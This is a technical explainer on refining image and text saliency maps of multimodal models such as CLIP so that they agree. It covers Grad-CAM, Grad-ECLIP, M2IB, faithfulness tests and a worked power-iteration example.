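# Refining saliency explanations of multimodal models so that image and text attributions agree

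## Image and text heatmaps, and what it means for them to agree

A saliency explanation gives each part of an input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to a model's output. Shown together, the attributions form a saliency map, or heatmap, which appears as a layer of colour over a photograph or as shading on the words of a sentence. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, most often an image and a text, so a single output can have two heatmaps, an image map over small square patches of the picture and a text map over the words.

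Both maps explain the same output, so a reader expects them to agree. If the text map highlights "frisbee" while the image map highlights a tree, the model, one of the maps or the caption may be at fault. Several research groups have tried to remove such mismatches by refinement, which changes an initial map in one or more steps to improve a stated objective. Others retrain the model until its maps agree. Both approaches need a consistency objective, a quantity that rises as the explanations agree more with each other or with the other input. No standard objective exists. Papers define agreement differently, and a change that improves agreement under one definition can reduce it under another.

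### From one score to two maps

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the usual model to start from, because its output is a single number about one image and one text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two encoders. One turns the image into a vector and the other turns the text into a vector, and a linear projection brings both vectors into the same space. These vectors are the embeddings. With a for the image's embedding and b for the text's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

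S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image–text pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true matches and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Their batch size was 32,768, so each batch had more than a billion false matches.

The image and caption are combined only in that final cosine. Nothing inside the image encoder depends on the caption, so a heatmap of the encoder's attention weights looks the same for every caption. The gradient of S, however, does depend on the caption. It measures how much S would change if some number inside the image encoder changed a little, and S is computed using the caption's embedding. Gradient methods can therefore produce an image map specific to both the image and the caption.

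Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked out the best-known method of this kind, for convolutional networks. A layer of such a network produces a stack of grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output y with respect to every cell of grid k and averages over the Z cells to get one weight for the grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), so that only regions that raise the output remain:

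αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. The output y can be any differentiable quantity, such as CLIP's cosine similarity.

Grad-CAM works less well on the many versions of CLIP that use a transformer as the image encoder. A vision transformer passes one vector, or token, per image patch through its layers, along with a class token, but only the last layer's class token goes into the embedding. The last layer's patch tokens don't affect S, so their gradients are zero. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had to apply Grad-CAM one layer earlier, and the resulting maps highlighted spots unrelated to the text.

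Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from the step that does feed the class token. In an attention layer the class token collects a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one from each patch. Grad-ECLIP scores patch i by

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ λᵢ vᵢₖ)

Here vᵢₖ is the k-th number in the value vector of patch i. The weight wₖ is the gradient of S with respect to the k-th number the class token receives, so it measures how much that number matters for this text. The factor λᵢ measures how strongly the class token attends to patch i. CLIP's own attention falls almost entirely on a handful of patches, which would leave most of the map blank, so Zhao and colleagues instead use the underlying match scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

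The text map uses the same formula, with the text encoder's end-of-sentence token in place of the class token and Hᵢ giving the score for a word. Zhao and colleagues use the last layer for images and sum the last eight for text, the settings that did best when they tested the maps. For a photograph with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", the highest-scoring words were "dog" and "frisbee", and the image map highlighted the corresponding regions. No term in the formula enforces this match. The two maps are calculated separately from the same score, so whether they agree depends on the model.

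### Four meanings of agreement

Subtracting one map from the other cannot measure their disagreement, because image patches have no counterparts among the words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, has 196 attributions, while the frisbee caption has six words. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026), which studies a medical relative of CLIP, numbers the patches from 1 to n and the text tokens from n + 1 upwards, so the two sets of indices do not overlap. Stretching the six word scores over 196 positions would not help, since the order of words in a sentence does not correspond to places in a picture. Measuring disagreement therefore requires some way to relate the two maps, and the literature contains four.

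Under the first meaning of agreement, each map should keep the parts of its own input that predict the embedding of the other input. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) presents M2IB, which aims for this with an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps what is informative about a target and discards the rest. M2IB optimises the image map and the text map separately, so each map agrees with the opposite input rather than with the other map.

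The second meaning of agreement is that captions with the same meaning, such as "a dog with a frisbee" and "a dog with a flying disc", should give the same image map. Here both maps lie on the same grid of patches, so one can be subtracted from the other. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) states such requirements as upper bounds. If someone swaps an input for an equivalent one, such as a synonym, the explanation of that input may change by no more than a constant times the size of the input change. A companion bound limits how far a small change in one input may move the explanation of the other, which is closer to the case of a reworded caption and an image map. A heatmap that ignores the text would also give the same map for every paraphrase, so this agreement is a good sign only if captions with different meanings give different maps.

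Under the third meaning, the image heatmap should cover the region that the text names. A person draws a box around the frisbee, and the score depends on how well the heatmap fills it. The score doesn't use the text heatmap, and its standard comes from outside the model.

The fourth drops the idea of two separate maps and scores words and regions in pairs. Let v be the model's score when only certain parts of the input are visible. For one patch and one word, the pair's score is

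v(both) − v(patch) − v(word) + v(neither)

The interaction between a patch and a word is positive when together they raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. *MultiSHAP* (2025) estimates this interaction for every patch-word pair by sampling many choices of which other parts stay visible, and puts the results in a table with a row for each patch and a column for each word. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) likewise splits CLIP's similarity score into individual effects and pairwise interactions.

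The first and third kinds can conflict. Suppose CLIP matches a photograph to "a cow in a field" largely because of the grass. A map of the first kind should keep the grass, because it helps predict the caption's embedding. But if the phrase under test is "cow" and the box surrounds the animal, highlighting the grass is an error under the third kind.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters for every method that refines image and text attributions to agree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard definitions, in which plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the paper describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case.

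Agarwal gives a medical example in which a model reads a chest X-ray and a clinical note and predicts pneumonia. The image map highlights hazy areas of the lungs, and the text map highlights "cough". A doctor would find both maps reasonable and consistent with each other. Yet the model may have ignored the X-ray and relied on the word "cough", which often accompanies pneumonia in the training data, and two maps made in isolation cannot rule this out. This is a concern for refining maps towards agreement, because matching maps are more persuasive than clashing ones whether or not they are faithful. Refinement can therefore make the maps more plausible without making them more faithful.

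Faithfulness is also much harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and sometimes produce conflicting results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

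### The standard tests

The most common proxies are the deletion and insertion tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and plots the model's confidence as pixels are removed. If the map highlights the pixels the model relied on, confidence drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

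The result depends on how one "removes" a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region pasted on a plain grey canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, tracking classification accuracy over 100 steps of 0.5% of the pixels each. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.137 and Grad-CAM −0.074. Raw attention scored −0.134, and Rollout, which combines attention across layers, scored −0.128. These two baselines ignore the text, so their maps would get a perfect score for treating paraphrases alike.

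For text maps, the same test removes or adds one word at a time. On captions from the MS COCO dataset, deleting words in Grad-ECLIP's order lowered CLIP's average image-retrieval score to 0.100, compared with 0.108 for the next best method and 0.284 for raw attention. Petsiuk and colleagues designed these tests for earlier models, but *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies them to Qwen3-VL-8B, which writes out its reasoning. It runs them once with image tokens alone and once with image and text tokens ranked together.

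Wang and colleagues compute confidence drop and confidence increase in one step. They keep what the map marks as important, by multiplying the image by its heatmap or keeping the top-scoring half of the text tokens, and compute CLIP's cosine similarity again. If o is the original similarity and s the new one, confidence drop is the average of max(0, o − s) over all pairs (lower is better), and confidence increase is the share of pairs for which s is greater than o (higher is better). If one pair goes from 0.30 to 0.28 and another from 0.25 to 0.27, confidence drop is 0.01 and confidence increase is 50%. A map scores well on both measures when it keeps what matches the other input. This is close to what M2IB optimises, so a good result for M2IB is less surprising here than on an unrelated test.

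Intersection over union (IoU) measures agreement in the third sense. The tester applies a threshold to turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask, then divides the area shared by the mask and the human-drawn region by the total area they cover. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. In the pointing game, a simpler measure, the tester checks only whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside the region.

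These measure plausibility, or at best the model's ability to find objects. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road it is on. A faithful heatmap would cover the road and score badly. Plausibility and faithfulness also diverged in the results of Zhao and colleagues. CLIPSurgery, which scores patches by how similar their features are to the text's embedding, had a higher IoU than Grad-ECLIP (0.347 against 0.287) but only about half its score on insertion minus deletion (0.070 against 0.137). CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, which fills the mask well but provides little basis for choosing which pixels to remove first in the deletion test. The choice of plausibility measure matters too, since Grad-ECLIP scored higher than CLIPSurgery on the pointing game (0.890 against 0.576).

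*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a trained network's weights are replaced with random ones. A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed this randomised-weights check and Guided Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps look sharper, failed it, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data used.

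### How much came from each input

None of these tests settles whether the pneumonia model used the X-ray. Finding out requires running the model with each input replaced in turn by a neutral stand-in, such as a blank image or an empty text. For example, the model's confidence in pneumonia might be 0.9 with both inputs, 0.5 with only the image, 0.8 with only the text, and 0.5 with neither.

The interaction is the part of the output that depends on image and text together and is not the sum of their separate effects:

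f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9 between the two inputs. It takes what an input adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second, and averages the two:

image = ½ [f(image only) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(text only)] = ½ (0 + 0.1) = 0.05

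text = ½ [f(text only) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(image only)] = ½ (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.4, the full rise in confidence. Each includes half of the interaction. The image's share consists only of that half, an eighth of the rise, because the X-ray alone does not change the confidence. A heatmap over the lungs, coloured relative to its own maximum, would look just as vivid if the image's share were seven eighths. *MM-SHAP* (2022) was an early use of Shapley values to measure how much vision-and-language models rely on each kind of input.

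A negative interaction can indicate redundancy, where either the image or the text alone is enough to produce the output. If the output is 0.9 with both inputs, 0.85 with either one alone and 0.5 with neither, the interaction is −0.3. Each input has a share of 0.2, although removing either lowers the output by only 0.05. A test that perturbs only one input would therefore find almost no effect. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) trace this problem to models that can answer questions about an image from the text alone.

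Papers define the interaction differently. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) multiplies it by one half, so the 0.1 above would be 0.05 in that paper's notation. The paper also adds the interaction to the two shares, which already include it. The total in its worked example is correct only because one share is given as 0.6 when it should be 0.625.

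What replaces a missing input matters more than the notation. Swift and colleagues studied models that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. In one model, the interaction made up 3.03% of the total when an average input replaced the missing one, and 12.13% when zeros did. They attributed the difference to the zeros, which gave the model an input unlike any in its data.

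## A worked example: two maps that correct each other in rounds

The most direct way to make an image map and a text map agree is to compute each from the other and repeat. M2IB instead optimises the two maps separately. The procedure below is an illustration small enough to check by hand. It is not a published method, though several published models alternate between image and text in a similar way.

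Take a photograph of a dog on a sofa with three patches (dog, sofa and wall) and a caption with two words that matter, "dog" and "sofa". A matrix S holds the similarity between each word and each patch:

| | dog patch | sofa patch | wall patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "sofa" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 0.5 between "dog" and the sofa patch could arise if the dog's tail lies across that patch. Suppose a saliency method has given a first image map v₀ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a first text map t₀ = (0.9, 0.1), so that both point to the dog. Each round then has two steps, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped:

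t ← S v, rescaled to sum to 1

v ← Sᵀ t, rescaled to sum to 1

A word scores highly if it is similar to high-scoring patches, and a patch scores highly if it is similar to high-scoring words. In the first round, S v₀ is (0.54, 0.26), which rescales to (0.675, 0.325). The dog patch then gets 0.6 × 0.675 + 0.2 × 0.325 = 0.47, and the sofa patch gets 0.5 × 0.675 + 0.9 × 0.325 = 0.63. The sofa patch scores higher because it is similar to both words.

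| Round | Text map ("dog", "sofa") | Image map (dog, sofa, wall) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900, 0.100 | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.392, 0.525, 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.325, 0.592, 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.452, 0.548 | 0.317, 0.599, 0.083 |
| Limit | 0.449, 0.551 | 0.316, 0.600, 0.083 |

The maps agree when each is the one S predicts from the other. A corresponding consistency objective is tᵀSv / (‖t‖ ‖v‖), which is large when high-scoring words are similar to high-scoring patches. It rises from 0.70 at the start to 1.06 after one round and 1.15 in the limit. The refinement worked by this measure, but it moved the object the maps agree on from the dog to the sofa.

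### Why the first maps stop mattering

Putting one step into the other shows that a full round multiplies the text map by SSᵀ and the image map by SᵀS, apart from the rescaling. Multiplying by the same matrix over and over is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector (a vector that the matrix stretches without turning). For the text map the matrix is

SSᵀ = [0.62 0.58; 0.58 0.86]

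with eigenvalues of about 1.332 and 0.148. Any text map is a sum of two parts, one along each eigenvector. Each round multiplies the first part by 1.332 and the second by 0.148, so the second shrinks relative to the first by a factor of nine. What remains is the leading eigenvector, which is (0.449, 0.551) when scaled to sum to 1.

The two maps converge to the leading pair of singular vectors of S, up to scaling. These two directions maximize the consistency objective, and the maximum, 1.15, is the largest singular value of S.

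Neither first map affects this limit. The first step overwrites the text map, and the influence of the image map shrinks with each round. Across all possible first image maps, the share of the word "dog" lies between 0.36 and 0.75 after one round, between 0.44 and 0.48 after two, and between 0.448 and 0.453 after three. Even an image map with all its weight on the wall becomes (0.33, 0.58, 0.08) after one round.

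The final agreement therefore reflects S rather than the original attributions. This would matter less if S recorded how the model reached its output, but S measures how similar features are, not how they affect the output. In a transformer CLIP, the last-layer patch tokens don't enter the score, so a matrix built from them can contain associations that had no effect on the score.

The same mathematics appeared in web search in the 1990s. *A Survey of Eigenvector Methods for Web Information Retrieval* (Langville and Meyer, 2005) describes HITS, an algorithm that gives every web page a hub score and an authority score. A page is a good hub if it links to good authorities, and a good authority if good hubs link to it. The updates are the two steps above with a matrix of links in place of S. HITS suffers from "topic drift", in which a heavily linked page on another subject comes to dominate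 the results for a query, much as the sofa patch comes to dominate in this example.

The limit doesn't depend on the start only if the matrix is irreducible, which here means the words and patches don't split into groups with zero similarity between them. In Langville and Meyer's example with four web pages, equal starting scores lead to authority scores of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and a different start leads to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). Likewise, if "dog" matched only the dog patch and "sofa" only the sofa patch, both at 0.9, the loop would preserve the first image map's balance between dog and sofa. Every entry of the S above is positive, so its limit is the same from any start.

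Real saliency methods have lost information in this way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that pass relevance scores back through a network from the output to the pixels. Several of them multiply the scores by a non-negative matrix at each layer. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The starting vector specifies the class to explain, so the heatmap stops depending on the class. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were almost identical.

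Of the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Negative entries in S would not generally prevent it in the loop above, because the loop uses the same symmetric matrix in every round. Power iteration converges for such matrices whatever the signs of their entries, as long as a single eigenvalue has the largest magnitude.

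A limit that doesn't depend on the starting maps is useful when the goal is to explain the matrix itself. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) treats a transformer's attention weights as the probabilities of a random walk between tokens. It uses the walk's steady state, called TokenRank, to measure how important each token is within one attention head. But presenting such a limit as a corrected version of the first maps is misleading.

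Stopping after a few rounds keeps some of the first map. *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) refines only the image side, by repeatedly multiplying a heatmap for one class by a matrix of affinities between patches. The paper normalises that matrix so that its rows and columns sum to 1. If all the affinities are positive, repeating the multiplication forever would spread the heatmap evenly over the image, so any benefit has to come from the early rounds. A box mask drawn from the first heatmap also limits how far the scores can spread.

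### Anchoring the updates to the first maps

A more dependable remedy is to mix each update with the original map, giving the original a weight α between 0 and 1:

t ← (1 − α) · rescaled(S v) + α t₀

v ← (1 − α) · rescaled(Sᵀ t) + α v₀

With α = 0 this is the earlier loop, and with α = 1 the first maps never change. Take α = 0.5. In the first round, the rescaled S v₀ is (0.675, 0.325) as before, and averaging it with t₀ gives (0.788, 0.213). The image update is (0.429, 0.488, 0.083) before mixing and (0.615, 0.294, 0.092) after. Further rounds change little, and the maps settle at

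t = (0.733, 0.267), v = (0.605, 0.303, 0.092)

Both maps still give the dog the most weight, though the sofa has gained some. If the first maps are reversed, so that v₀ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and t₀ = (0.1, 0.9), the loop settles at t = (0.253, 0.747) and v = (0.175, 0.733, 0.092) with the same S and α. Without the anchor, both starts would have ended at the same pair of maps.

The dependence is easier to see without the rescaling, because the fixed point then has a formula:

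v = α [I − (1 − α)² SᵀS]⁻¹ [v₀ + (1 − α) Sᵀ t₀]

Here I is the identity matrix, and the loop converges if (1 − α)² times the largest eigenvalue of SᵀS is below 1. Both initial maps appear on the right-hand side, so changing either one generally changes the result.

The choice of α can change which object scores highest. With α = 0.2 and the original dog-first maps, the text map settles at (0.577, 0.423) and the image map at (0.447, 0.466, 0.087). The highest-scoring word is "dog", but the highest-scoring patch is the sofa. This light anchor has produced a mismatch that was absent from both the first maps and the unanchored limit. A heavy anchor, however, preserves any errors in the first maps.

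PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, uses the same device. At each step it mixes the scores that flow along links with a fixed "personalization" vector. According to Langville and Meyer, Google originally reported a weight of 0.85 on the links, which leaves 0.15 for the vector. More weight on the vector speeds up convergence but makes less use of the links. *Unsupervised Visual and Textual Information Fusion in Multimedia Retrieval* (2014) describes a version for images and text, in which a random walk over documents favors those whose text initially matched the query.

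### Published models that alternate between image and text

The published methods closest to this loop alternate inside a model, on its attention or its features, with weights learned in training. *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) is an early example with two designs. One computes a matrix of affinities between words and image regions, and uses the matrix and its transpose to carry information between the question and the image. The other works in alternating steps, first summarising the question, then using the summary to weight the image regions, and finally using the weighted image to weight the words.

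The second design stops after that single exchange, and Lu and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate with each round. The accuracies were close, with taking turns scoring 60.5% against 60.1% on one question-answering dataset and 62.9% against 63.3% on another.

Later models repeat the exchange. *Aligning Visual Regions and Textual Concepts for Semantic-Grounded Image Representations* (2019) refines image features and textual concepts over several rounds with the same parameters, much as the loop above reuses S. *SIGMA* (2026), which locates the edited parts of an image, updates its visual features from the edit instruction and then updates the instruction features from the new visual ones. Each update is added to the previous state, so the starting features remain in the sum.

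Park and Kang (2026), in *Mutual Equilibrium*, come closest to the idea of two sides that correct each other until they agree. Their model, MEQ, keeps one state for the image and one for the text. They define agreement as a fixed point, where another round would change neither state. Each update combines the state itself, the other state and features taken afresh from the raw input. Park and Kang show that without those features, the model can suffer "fixed point collapse", in which the states end up the same for every image and text. This failure is more severe than the one in the dog-and-sofa example, where the limit still depends on the input through S.

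They also drew Grad-CAM heatmaps at successive rounds for photographs of camouflaged animals, with captions of the form "A [NAME] is hidden in the picture". In three of the four examples shown, the heatmap moved onto the hidden animal within the first few rounds, and in the fourth it never did. The heatmaps changed because the model's internal states changed, so the rounds refined the model's computation rather than a finished explanation. Four examples give little evidence of how often this works.

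The experiments give firmer evidence that quality can fall as the states converge. Park and Kang normally read the states after ten rounds. When they continued to 300, the change per round shrank and accuracy fell on all five datasets. On the question-answering dataset VQA v2, the relative change fell from 0.074 to 0.0015 while accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 27.4%. Some loss at 300 rounds is unsurprising because they had trained the model for ten, but choosing by agreement alone would have meant choosing the worse answers.

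Training for agreement caused a different problem. Park and Kang added a penalty on the change that a further round would make. On VQA v2, the model reduced this penalty by almost closing a gate that controls the updates, so each state copied itself and no information passed between image and text. Accuracy was 54.29% with the penalty and 63.33% without it. Forcing the exchange back on while keeping the penalty gave 53.35%, so the lost exchange doesn't by itself explain the lower accuracy. On another dataset, VCR, the penalty raised accuracy from 60.49% to 62.95%.

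### Deleting what the maps highlight

In the dog-and-sofa example, the first maps and the refined maps give different explanations of the model's score. We can test which is right by deleting the highlighted parts and rerunning the model. Suppose CLIP's score for the photograph and caption is 0.30, and it drops to 0.28 when the sofa patch is covered and to 0.19 when the dog patch is covered. Then the first image map had the patches in the right order, and the refinement reversed them. If the two results were swapped, the refinement would have corrected a mistake. S and both pairs of maps are the same in either case, so we can only tell which is true by rerunning the model, not by doing more rounds of refinement.

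The text map needs the same check, with "dog" and then "sofa" removed from the caption. Deletion can also help choose α, as long as the result is judged on different examples. Covering the dog and sofa patches together is also worthwhile, since either one alone may keep the score high.

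## M2IB: keeping what predicts the other input

M2IB, by Wang and colleagues, runs the model throughout, whereas the loop in the dog-and-sofa example refined its maps without running the model again. M2IB adds noise inside CLIP's image encoder and looks for the features that must stay clean for the output to match the caption. It then does the same inside the text encoder, with the image as the target, so the maps agree in the sense that each keeps what predicts the other input.

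### Masking features with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) developed the technique for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow*. They mixed random noise into the numbers (features) in one of a trained classifier's intermediate layers. A mask controls how much of each feature is kept, from 1, where the feature passes through unchanged, to 0, where noise replaces it completely. They adjusted the mask to let in as much noise as possible while the classifier still predicted the right class.

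M2IB mixes signal and noise in nearly the same way:

zⱼ = mⱼ fⱼ + σ(1 − mⱼ) εⱼ

Here fⱼ is a feature, mⱼ its mask value, εⱼ a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ the scale of the noise.

A classifier has a correct label to aim for, but an image and its caption are both inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore use the embedding of the other input as the target. If X is an input, Z its noisy features and E an embedding, the two objectives are

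F_image = I(Z_image; E_text) − β I(Z_image; X_image)

F_text = I(Z_text; E_image) − β I(Z_text; X_text)

I(A; B) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The fit term, on the left, rewards features that predict the other input. The compression term, on the right, penalises features for carrying information about their own input. β sets how much similarity the method trades for a simpler map.

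### From mutual information to cosine similarity

Neither term can be computed exactly, because both depend on how Z is distributed over all possible inputs. Wang and colleagues replace each with a bound they can compute.

The compression term compares the distribution of Z for one image with its distribution over all images. The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. Wang and colleagues substitute a standard normal distribution q for the unknown overall one. The error this introduces is itself a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and the result is an upper bound:

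I(Z; X) ≤ average of KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z))

The fit term needs the probability of the caption's embedding given Z. Here the substitute is a normal distribution centred on g(Z), where g stands for the remaining layers of the image encoder. This gives a lower bound, apart from a constant that the mask can't change. Both embeddings have length 1, so the logarithm of the normal density is, again up to a constant,

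−½ ‖E − g(Z)‖² = cos(E, g(Z)) − 1

The fit term has become CLIP's own matching score, computed from noisy features. For one image and caption, M2IB maximises

average over the noise of cos(E_text, g(Z_image)) − β · KL

The first part is a lower bound and the subtracted part is an upper bound, so their difference is a lower bound on the original objective. Raising this bound doesn't guarantee that the original objective rises too.

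The KL penalty has a simple formula. For one feature f with mask value m, it is

½ [m²f² + σ²(1 − m)² − 1 − ln(σ²(1 − m)²)]

With σ = 1 and f = 2, the penalty is 0 at m = 0, 0.82 at m = 0.5 and 3.43 at m = 0.9, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. Opening the mask further improves the objective only if the cosine rises by more than β times the added penalty. The penalty also depends on the noise scale σ. With σ² = 0.1, it is 0.70 even when the mask is fully closed, so β and σ have to be chosen together.

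### Ten copies and ten steps

M2IB fits a new mask for every image–caption pair and does not change CLIP's weights. It uses the training set-up of Schulz and colleagues, in which every mask value starts at about 0.993, so almost no noise enters at first. The method makes ten copies of the input, adds different noise to each to steady the result, and runs them through the rest of the encoder. It then computes the objective and updates the mask with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 1. It stops after ten such steps. Wang and colleagues saw no significant difference with more steps or other learning rates.

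To make the heatmap, M2IB sums the final KL penalties over all the features of each patch or word. A high total means that much information had to pass through that patch or word. Wang and colleagues report that M2IB took 100 forward passes and 1.2 seconds per pair. RISE, which covers the input with random masks and records the scores, took about 2,300 passes and 7.8 seconds.

Schulz and colleagues could guarantee that a region with zero penalty is unnecessary for the prediction, but the network may still use that region when there is no noise. A photograph with two dogs might need only one to match "a dog", and the compression term favours dropping the other. In Wang and colleagues' examples, M2IB still found repeated objects, but it sometimes highlighted only part of a large object, such as a bridge or the sea. They suggest that CLIP may rely on only a few patterns in such images, and note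 that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area.

The fit term also rewards raising the similarity, whatever its original value. In the classifier version, the probability of the target class was usually close to 1 after optimisation. Schulz and colleagues took this as a sign that the mask had removed only evidence against the class. An M2IB map can likewise leave out a part of the photograph that lowered CLIP's score, even though that part helps explain the score.

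### Separate masks for image and text

M2IB optimises the two masks separately, so it fits the image mask to the embedding of the whole caption, regardless of which words the text mask keeps, and the text mask to the embedding of the whole image. No loss term compares the two maps, so any agreement between them is indirect.

In the photograph captioned "A dog is playing with frisbee", the image mask may drop the frisbee if CLIP can match the full caption well from the dog alone. The text mask may likewise drop "dog" if the word "frisbee" is enough to match the full photograph. Both masks would then score well on their own objectives while pointing to different objects. This is most likely when an input is redundant, meaning that several of its parts each carry enough information. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, notes that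 bottleneck methods measure how much information reaches the output. This is separate from whether the information is redundant, specific to one input or available only from both together.

Confidence drop and confidence increase wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because they mask one input at a time. A more direct test would keep only the highlighted parts of both inputs and compute their similarity. A picture of only the dog should match poorly with the text "frisbee".

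### Results on photographs and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, and 500 from MS-CXR, which pairs chest X-rays with descriptions of medical findings. MS-CXR also has boxes around the findings, which allow an IoU test. For the X-rays they used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology data.

Besides confidence drop and increase, they used ROAR+ (Remove and Retrain). They removed the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels or half of the words, fine-tuned CLIP on what remained, and measured its loss on intact pairs it had not trained on. The ROAR+ score is the percentage by which this loss exceeds the loss after fine-tuning on intact data. A high score means the map highlighted parts the model needed to learn from.

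The other methods included RISE, Grad-CAM, a plain gradient map and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled masks. Another, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, accumulates relevance across attention layers.

| Data and test | M2IB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Web images: confidence drop (lower is better) | 1.11 | 1.12 (RISE) |
| Web images: confidence increase | 41.55 | 37.41 (Chefer) |
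| Web images: ROAR+ | 10.59 | 7.66 (Chefer) |
| Web captions: confidence drop (lower is better) | 1.06 | 1.06 (Chefer) |
| Web captions: confidence increase | 38.55 | 46.87 (KernelSHAP) |
| Web captions: ROAR+ | 60.41 | 53.57 (Chefer) |
| X-rays: confidence drop (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.81 (gradient) |
| X-rays: confidence increase | 45.92 | 35.08 (gradient) |
| X-rays: ROAR+ | 38.70 | 25.46 (gradient) |
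| X-rays: IoU | 22.59 | 21.65 (Chefer) |
| X-ray texts: confidence drop (lower is better) | 2.28 | 1.16 (RISE) |
| X-ray texts: confidence increase | 35.48 | 57.20 (RISE) |
| X-ray texts: ROAR+ | 16.31 | 15.79 (gradient) |

M2IB did best on every image test, though its lead in IoU was less than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that IoU was low overall because the heatmaps follow irregular shapes while the reference regions are boxes, and because the model was never trained to locate findings.

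M2IB passed the randomised-weights check. Its image and text maps both changed as Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP's weights layer by layer, from the last to the first. Its maps for X-rays were also more accurate with the fine-tuned model than with the original CLIP, as they should be if they reflect what the model has learned.

### Scoring a map by the quantity it was tuned on

Confidence drop and confidence increase use the same cosine similarity that M2IB's fit term maximises. This gives M2IB an advantage on these tests over Grad-CAM, which doesn't search for a mask that gives a high similarity. However, M2IB adds noise to features inside the encoder, while the tests remove pixels or words.

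The text results suggest that this kind of advantage matters. RISE and KernelSHAP also test masks and record the resulting similarity. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to the small number of possible masks for a short caption, which lets them find nearly the best one. But the advantage disappears under ROAR+. On X-ray texts, RISE had a better confidence increase than M2IB (57.20 against 35.48) but a lower ROAR+ score (12.09 against 16.31). The same reversal occurs for KernelSHAP on web captions, where it scored 47.46 on ROAR+ against 60.41 for M2IB.

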